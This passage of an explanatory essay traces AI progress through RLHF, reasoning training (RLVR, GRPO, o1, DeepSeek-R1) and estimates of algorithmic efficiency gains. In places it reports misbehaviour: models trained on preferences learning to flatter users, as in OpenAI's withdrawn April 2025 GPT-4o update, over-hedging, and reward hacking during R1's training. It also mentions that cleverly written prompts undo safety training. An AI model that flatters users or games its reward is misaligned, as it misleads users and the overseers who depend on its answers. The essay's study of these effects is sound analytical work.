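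In the same data, a good prompt improved GPT-3's answers more than making the model 130 times larger did, although a prompt changes none of the parameters. Much of what GPT-3 lacked, then, was a clear indication of what to do. The small amount of compute used to train InstructGPT from GPT-3 supports this. Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning took about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, and the fine-tuning before it about 0.1%. (Davidson and colleagues put the total at 0.31%, but they counted training tokens, which probably leaves out much of the compute used to generate and score answers.) InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and about code, although these made up a tiny part of its further training. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests until OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text back in, and even then it remained behind on a few.

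*LIMA* (2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style to use with users. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. According to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged its replies as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of cases. That is impressive for 1,000 examples, but they preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. Like the InstructGPT comparison, this one measures people's preferences, which style strongly influences.

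*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such results show only that superficial methods can achieve some of what preference training does, not how much of ordinary preference training is superficial. It also notes that users can easily undo a model's safety training with cleverly written prompts, as one would expect if the original behaviour were still present. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds that supporters of the hypothesis have relied on different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, or that a prompt is enough. Critics have exploited the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program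 that performs a task.

The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests why the dispute is partly about words. Suppose a base model gives a good answer once in 20,000 attempts, and preference training raises that to once in two. The base model could already produce the answer, but no user would have said that it could do the task. For InstructGPT the change was usually less extreme, as with the programming question that GPT-3 already answered half the time. On the evidence so far, preference training mostly makes existing abilities reliable and easy to use. It is a poor way to teach facts. OpenAI warned that imitating a human's answer can mislead a model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the human knows. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check may add more, since its reward doesn't depend on human preferences.

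### Models that flatter

A model trained on preferences also learns the labellers' weaknesses. OpenAI admitted when it announced ChatGPT that the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged too much because they had told labellers to reward humility.

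Flattery can arise in the same way. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start, and raters choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible policy under the penalised reward would then favour the flattering answer by

$$e^{0.405/0.1} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1$$

or about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a mild bias in the raters can still become a strong habit in the model.

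In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it praised and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI said several changes had combined badly, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in trials with a small number of users, and OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a specific test for flattery. Users' approval was part of the cause, so more feedback of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem.

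### The lags

The research lag was five years, from the 2017 experiments to InstructGPT in 2022. It was three years if we count the Reddit summaries of 2020 as the breakthrough, and 11 if we start from the 2011 work on learning from ratings. GPT-3 didn't exist until 2020, so for the first three of the five years there was no language model that capable to train this way.

RLHF took about a year to become widely adopted after the InstructGPT paper. ChatGPT came out eight months after the paper, and in 2023 Davidson and colleagues described RLHF as standard practice.

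## Training models to reason: from step-by-step prompts to o1 and DeepSeek-R1

People are slow and unreliable judges of a long calculation, but a program can often check the answer at once. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks to train a model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned this way to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Both solved nearly 80% of the problems in a mathematics contest where OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had solved 9%. The main ideas behind these models were by then between two and 32 years old.

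### Learning from a score

Backpropagation needs a slope, but a program that marks answers right or wrong doesn't supply one, because changing a parameter slightly doesn't make a wrong answer slightly less wrong. Policy-gradient methods get around this by adjusting how likely the model is to give each answer. Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 paper on backpropagation, published an early version in 1992. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, as a policy-gradient method.

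If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the answer earns reward $r(y)$, the average reward is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

The slope of $\pi(y)$ equals $\pi(y)$ times the slope of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y)$$

This is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate it from a few samples. The only slope required is that of $\ln \pi(y)$, which backpropagation can compute. Each sampled answer then becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average slope, because the probabilities add up to 1, but it can make the estimate much less noisy. If that number is the average reward, better-than-average answers become more likely and worse-than-average answers less likely.

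### Writing out the steps

A transformer does a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, which may be too few for a problem with many steps. If the model writes down its intermediate results, it can read them back and build on them. Researchers have trained models to do this since at least 2017. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the "scratchpads" that Maxwell Nye and colleagues introduced in 2021 to hold intermediate computations, mainly for working out what a program does.

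In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues got a similar effect without any training. Each example in their few-shot prompts included the reasoning as well as the answer. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they also included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

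Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PaLM set a new record, beating a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task that used a second model to check its answers. Scores on problems that needed only one step rose very little or fell.

Wei and colleagues also tested some simpler explanations. Having the model write a row of dots before answering, to give it more computation, made almost no difference. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help much either, though it should have if the reasoning only helped the model recall relevant knowledge. So the content of the steps seems to matter. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

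Later in 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used such reasoning as training data in a method called STaR. Their model wrote out reasoning for many questions. They fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. This is close to policy-gradient learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no baseline subtracted from the reward.

When only the final answer is rewarded, a model can get full credit for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and no credit for a good argument with one mistake. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model to judge individual steps instead. DeepSeek tried this for R1 but abandoned it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), steps are hard to define and hard to check, and training against a learned reward model leads to reward hacking. R1's mathematical training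 therefore went back to checking the final answer.

### GRPO

PPO compares each answer's reward with a prediction from another network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model in training. The value model has to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one will be right, which is difficult when the only reward comes at the end. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward replaces the prediction. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

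$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
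| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely. It doesn't separate the good steps of the first answer from the bad ones, so it reinforces a pointless detour as much as the key idea. Over many questions, the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely.

The advantage of a right answer is larger when right answers are rare. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1, a single right answer would have an advantage of 3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually needs many more answers per question than PPO, because GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group.

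GRPO keeps two safeguards from PPO. The first, also used in preference training, penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model. DeepSeek made this penalty weak and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. The second limits how much the training objective can reward a change in a token's probability before the model writes a new set of answers. DeepSeek set this limit very loosely for R1 because a tight one cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse.

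### Why a good base model had to come first

If all four answers are wrong, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0 and so is the standard deviation, which would mean dividing by zero. Implementations avoid that by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. The same happens if all four answers are right. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for having the right format, so a group of failures could still teach the model about layout.)

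A question is therefore useful only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. For a group of 16 independent answers, the chance of a mixed group is $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$, where $p$ is the chance that any one answer is right:

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the group is mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
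| 99% | 15% |

Reinforcement learning on hard questions wastes nearly all its computation when the base model is weak, because the model produces almost no correct answers to reinforce. DeepSeek-V3's base model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, when its reinforcement learning began. Models from the early 2020s would probably have failed nearly all of them.

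DeepSeek ran into this problem itself. It first tried a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, and DeepSeek advised others to start with large ones. But a small model seems to be enough if its pretraining included the right material, so size was probably not the real obstacle. In another experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team had specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists another 7-billion-parameter model, from Xiaomi, that reached 56.4% by reinforcement learning from its base model.

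RLVR also needs questions whose answers a program can check quickly. Epoch AI points out that a robot arm may take several minutes to attempt a task, whereas a computer can check thousands of mathematical answers in parallel. DeepSeek compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran code on test cases.

### The results of o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, so DeepSeek's account is the main source on how this kind of training works. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without any examples of good reasoning. All the scores below are averages for a single attempt at each AIME problem, as DeepSeek reports them:

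| Before | AIME 2024 | After | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | o1 (December 2024 version) | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3's base model | 15.6% | R1-Zero | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | R1 | 79.8% |

The middle row is the cleanest comparison, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3's post-training used answers from an early version of R1. The first version of DeepSeek's paper reported a score of 71.0% for R1-Zero, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) and other early commentary repeat that figure.

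The 2024 problems were public before DeepSeek finished training, so some could have been in the training text. On 15 problems from the 2025 contest, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13% for GPT-4o. The test was small, but memorised answers can't explain a difference that large.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not favor longer answers. The model began to check its work and to try other approaches when one failed. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Late in the run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

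These habits may not have been new, since Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found similar self-correction in base models before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some of its pretraining text came from web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from o1, DeepSeek repeated the training on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which predates o1, and that model improved too.

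R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese and followed instructions badly. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before further reinforcement learning. An early version of R1 scored only 59.0% on AIME, so the readable examples seem to have lowered accuracy somewhat, which later stages restored. DeepSeek used preference training only for the last 400 steps, because more of it led the model to exploit the reward.

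DeepSeek also used R1 to write 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller models on them, a process called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score.

This training took surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and took $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, at a cost of roughly $1 million. That estimate may be too high. DeepSeek now says that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, which would come to only about 0.2 trillion tokens even if every answer had reached the maximum length.

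### Epoch's estimate of a tenfold gain

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models against their training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided this by GPT-4o's training compute. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

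Near the top of a test, a small error in the score can change this method's estimate a lot. Suppose, as a simplification, that the odds of a right answer rise in proportion to training compute. If a model scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 90%, the odds rise from 1 to 9, so the estimated gain is ninefold. Going from 97% to 99% would imply a threefold gain, although the score rises by only 2 points.

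Across several pairs of models and three tests of mathematics and science, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks the gain on these tests may be larger than the gain from the transformer, but it calls parts of its method suspicious. It had few data points, some test questions may have been in the training data, and nobody outside the companies knows which ordinary model each reasoning model started from. Some improvements counted in the curve as effects of extra compute also came from better pretraining methods, which would make the estimate too low.

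The measured gain from reasoning also depends on the choice of tests. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Gains were weak on a test of creative writing and on one of guessing where a photograph was taken. Most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. But benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, which suit RLVR, so a tenfold gain on contest mathematics is weak evidence of the gain on office work.

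### Paying for the gain at each use

Reasoning models do better partly because of their training and partly because they write much more before answering. On a collection of contest problems from 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them, while GPT-4o used an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without "extended thinking", a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. It assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It estimated the effect of the training by comparing 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, then measured the additional gain from turning extended thinking on. The two contributed roughly equally. Because the gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from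 each.

Even without extended thinking, however, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the "training" half also comes from longer answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, therefore compared the models at equal length, using the same data:

| Test | Improvement at equal length | Further improvement from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points |
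| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

On this reading, between 8% and 37% of the improvement requires computation only once, during training, while the rest requires extra computation every time someone uses the model. On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the old model's answers.

Longer answers bring most of the improvement in reasoning models, but only because training has taught the models to use the extra tokens. Models without that training get little out of them. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o attempt each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas a model working through one long chain of reasoning can go back and correct a mistake.

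### New ability or better aim?

Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems that its base model could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Take a base model and a trained model on just two problems:

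| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on one attempt but has lost the ability to solve B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base models were also already likely to produce the kind of reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, a model distilled from R1, meaning that it was trained on R1's reasoning, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

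One reply is that base models sometimes guess. AIME answers are whole numbers, so with enough attempts, wrong reasoning will sometimes produce the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is correct too. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. They checked only a few dozen problems, but guessing can't explain their results in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

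Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what follows from it. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it does make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Even though the total fell, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, although a larger number changed from solvable to failing every attempt.

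Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would get no training signal from these problems, because every attempt's reward would equal the group's average. Chen and colleagues instead give a wrong answer a reward of −1 and apparently don't subtract the average, so training makes the failed answers less likely and others more likely. This is good evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves, though some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably just unlikely to be solved. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

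Two other papers agree that the standard method is at fault. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model has sampled a right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a better sequence of training problems can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model.

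As with preference training, the dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making simple steps more reliable. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost always fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. A claim that an ability was "already in the base model" therefore needs to state the number of attempts.

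RLVR may be more able to add new abilities on tasks that involve many separate actions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that look up information with tools, and found that the trained model's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts. Training mainly improved how the model used the information it found, rather than how it searched. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that RLVR makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may add abilities at the edge of its competence.

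For contest mathematics, then, most of the measured improvement in open models probably comes from giving correct answers more often to problems they could already solve in some attempts. This still helps users a great deal, since they usually want one answer and have no way to pick the right one out of 256. But the finding is weak evidence about the strongest closed models, whose developers may have spent far more compute on reinforcement learning than was used in any of these experiments.

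### A faster trend after April 2024

Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that this acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and with leading laboratories' greater focus on reinforcement learning. By a separate measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024.

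Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the acceleration, since they raised scores on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks. But the index sped up five months before OpenAI released o1, so the first part of the acceleration must have another cause or be an artifact of where the fitted line bends. The earlier rate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI extended the index back to 2021 and warns against relying on values from before 2023. Training data and ordinary pretraining were improving over the same period, and one index can't separate their effects from those of RLVR.

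In 2025 Epoch AI also expected that the fastest growth in compute for reasoning training might not last. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much compute as its predecessor, o1, and released it four months later. The tenfold figure probably counts only the reasoning stage. Compute for this stage can grow that fast while it is a small part of the total, but at ten times every few months it would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow too. Developers might also run short of suitable problems.

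The index shows no such slowdown so far. It stood at 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and at 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That doesn't refute the argument about compute, because developers don't publish how much they spend on reasoning training. Growth in that spending may well have slowed while better methods and data made up the difference, a possibility Epoch AI had allowed for.

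### The lags

The research lag was two years, from STaR in 2022 to o1 in 2024. STaR is the best starting point because it combined written reasoning with training on checked answers. The lag would be three years if measured from the scratchpads of 2021, or 32 years if measured from Williams's 1992 paper on policy gradients. For part of that time, base models were too weak for the method to work on hard problems. Even in early 2024, GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on competition problems from 46.8% to only 51.7%.

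DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. In 2025, less than a year after the first reasoning model came out, Epoch AI described such models as widely adopted in the industry.

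## How much of the progress these ideas explain

Researchers have estimated the gains from most of the seven ideas one at a time. Working out how much of AI's progress the ideas explain also requires an estimate of the total, and those estimates vary widely. Some find that each year the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by less than half, others that it falls 60-fold. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things.

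### An eight-month halving time

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models. For 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, they knew the size, the amount of training text and the loss on a standard collection of text. They fitted a version of the 2022 scaling law in which models use their resources better every year:

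$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}} \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, $Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The rates $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly each parameter and each token become more useful. Suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12. Over two years they grow 2-fold and 4-fold. Effective compute is proportional to their product, so it grows 8-fold, doubling every eight months.

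The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, that rate gives a gain of about 20,000-fold, close to the often-quoted figure of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues give for 2014 to 2023. (Gundlach and colleagues date that figure to 2012–2023, but the original calculation starts in 2014.) The ends of the confidence interval give ten-year gains of about 340-fold and 100 million-fold, so the 22,000 figure is much less precise than it looks. Ho and colleagues also warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data.

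Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor reduced the prediction error, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, 81% of the improvement came from more parameters and text, and 19% from using them better. Across several such comparisons, scaling accounted for 60% to 95%.

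### Differences between laboratories

The formula gives all models of the same date the same algorithmic quality, although some laboratories clearly have better methods than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose the size of a training run after seeing how good their methods are. If those with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and understates algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with better methods may decide not to pay for a huge amount of text because it can beat its rivals without it, in which case the fit overstates progress.

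Whitfill simulated both possibilities using the real models' dates and amounts of text, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of the methods and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, but the error can be large. There is some evidence that laboratories differ a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tracked the smallest models able to reach a fixed benchmark score, and found that company-specific and shared progress contributed about equally to their growing efficiency.

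Whitfill also notes that controlled experiments put the exponent $\beta$ at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has $\beta$ in its denominator, so the fit may overstate the rate about ninefold. Taken literally, this correction would lengthen the halving time to more than six years and reduce the ten-year gain from 20,000-fold to about threefold.

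Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the small exponent has a more benign explanation. Ho and colleagues' main formula has no floor for the loss, whereas the experiments subtract one. Most of a good model's loss is floor, so leaving it in makes $\beta$ look several times smaller. But leaving it in should also shrink the numerator by the same factor, so the rate of progress should stay about the same. Ho and colleagues report that including a floor made no practical difference to their halving time. Whitfill's general objection stands, but it justifies widening the error bars in both directions more than dividing the estimate by nine.

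### Taking a modern transformer apart

A statistical trend can't show which ideas produced the gain. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each attention step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
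| AdamW | SGD with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | The fixed patterns of the 2017 transformer | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a replacement for the simple adjustment in each unit | GeLU, an earlier one | 1.17 |
| Recent learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | below 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their individual gains. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold improvement when they compared the modern transformer directly with an LSTM. For four of the changes made since 2017, the product was 3.55, while the measured gain was 1.33 using fitted curves and 2.7 using individual training runs, so the measurement is itself uncertain by a factor of two. The combined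 gain is likely smaller because the parts of a modern model suit each other, so putting one old part into it reduces efficiency more than the same part did in the model it came from.

Rough estimates from other studies multiply the gain by 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the total to about 76-fold, and the statistical estimate is nearly 300 times that.

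### A lead that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain at larger scales. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, they fitted these curves:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\, C^{-0.067} \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\, C^{-0.093}$$

Because the exponents differ, the gain varies with scale. It is proportional to

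$$C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

and so nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach 4.4, it needs 29 times as much. By contrast, a transformer with the older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), and the choice between SGD and AdamW made little difference to the slope.

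The 29-fold figure already seems to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, the LSTM reaches a loss of 4.4 at about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, but the largest LSTM run used only about $10^{17}$ FLOP by the usual approximation. The transformer's compute at that loss is well within the tested range.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

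| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the others, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts as twice a 10-fold gain. By this measure, two scale-dependent changes produced 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could trace. The total gain they traced is smaller than 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Better text and many small, unmeasured innovations could make up the difference.

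But the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the losses measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. It has also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract they presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gives 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share from scale-dependent changes has stayed near 90%, so it seems more reliable than the total.

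The choice of settings could bias the result either way. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs, which might do better with more tuning. But all the models read passages of only 128 tokens, and LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens in long passages, so the experiment may well understate the transformer's advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the study as conclusive evidence that progress has favoured large scales. Results from models with fewer than 30 million parameters are not conclusive, though an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers had the steeper curve.

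The statistical approach yields a much smaller estimate of the transformer's gain. Ho and colleagues put it at a factor of 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7, or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues get a factor of about 77 even at 2017 levels of compute. They cite Ho and colleagues for a similar figure of 60, but this appears to be Hernandez and Brown's result for one translation test, which Ho and colleagues quote. The two methods would disagree even with perfect data. Ho and colleagues modelled the transformer as a fixed proportional reduction in the loss, plus a steady yearly trend shared by all models. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, their model counts much of that growth as part of the shared trend.

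### Why the rate depends on the reference

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress is meaningful only relative to a chosen older method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the budget, which grows 4.1-fold a year. The developer's algorithmic gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against dense transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

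Both figures are correct, but neither reflects any new idea. The 63% measures how much worse off the developer would be with LSTMs, which nobody was going to use. A developer with a fixed budget would get none of that growth. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of new algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over the same period.

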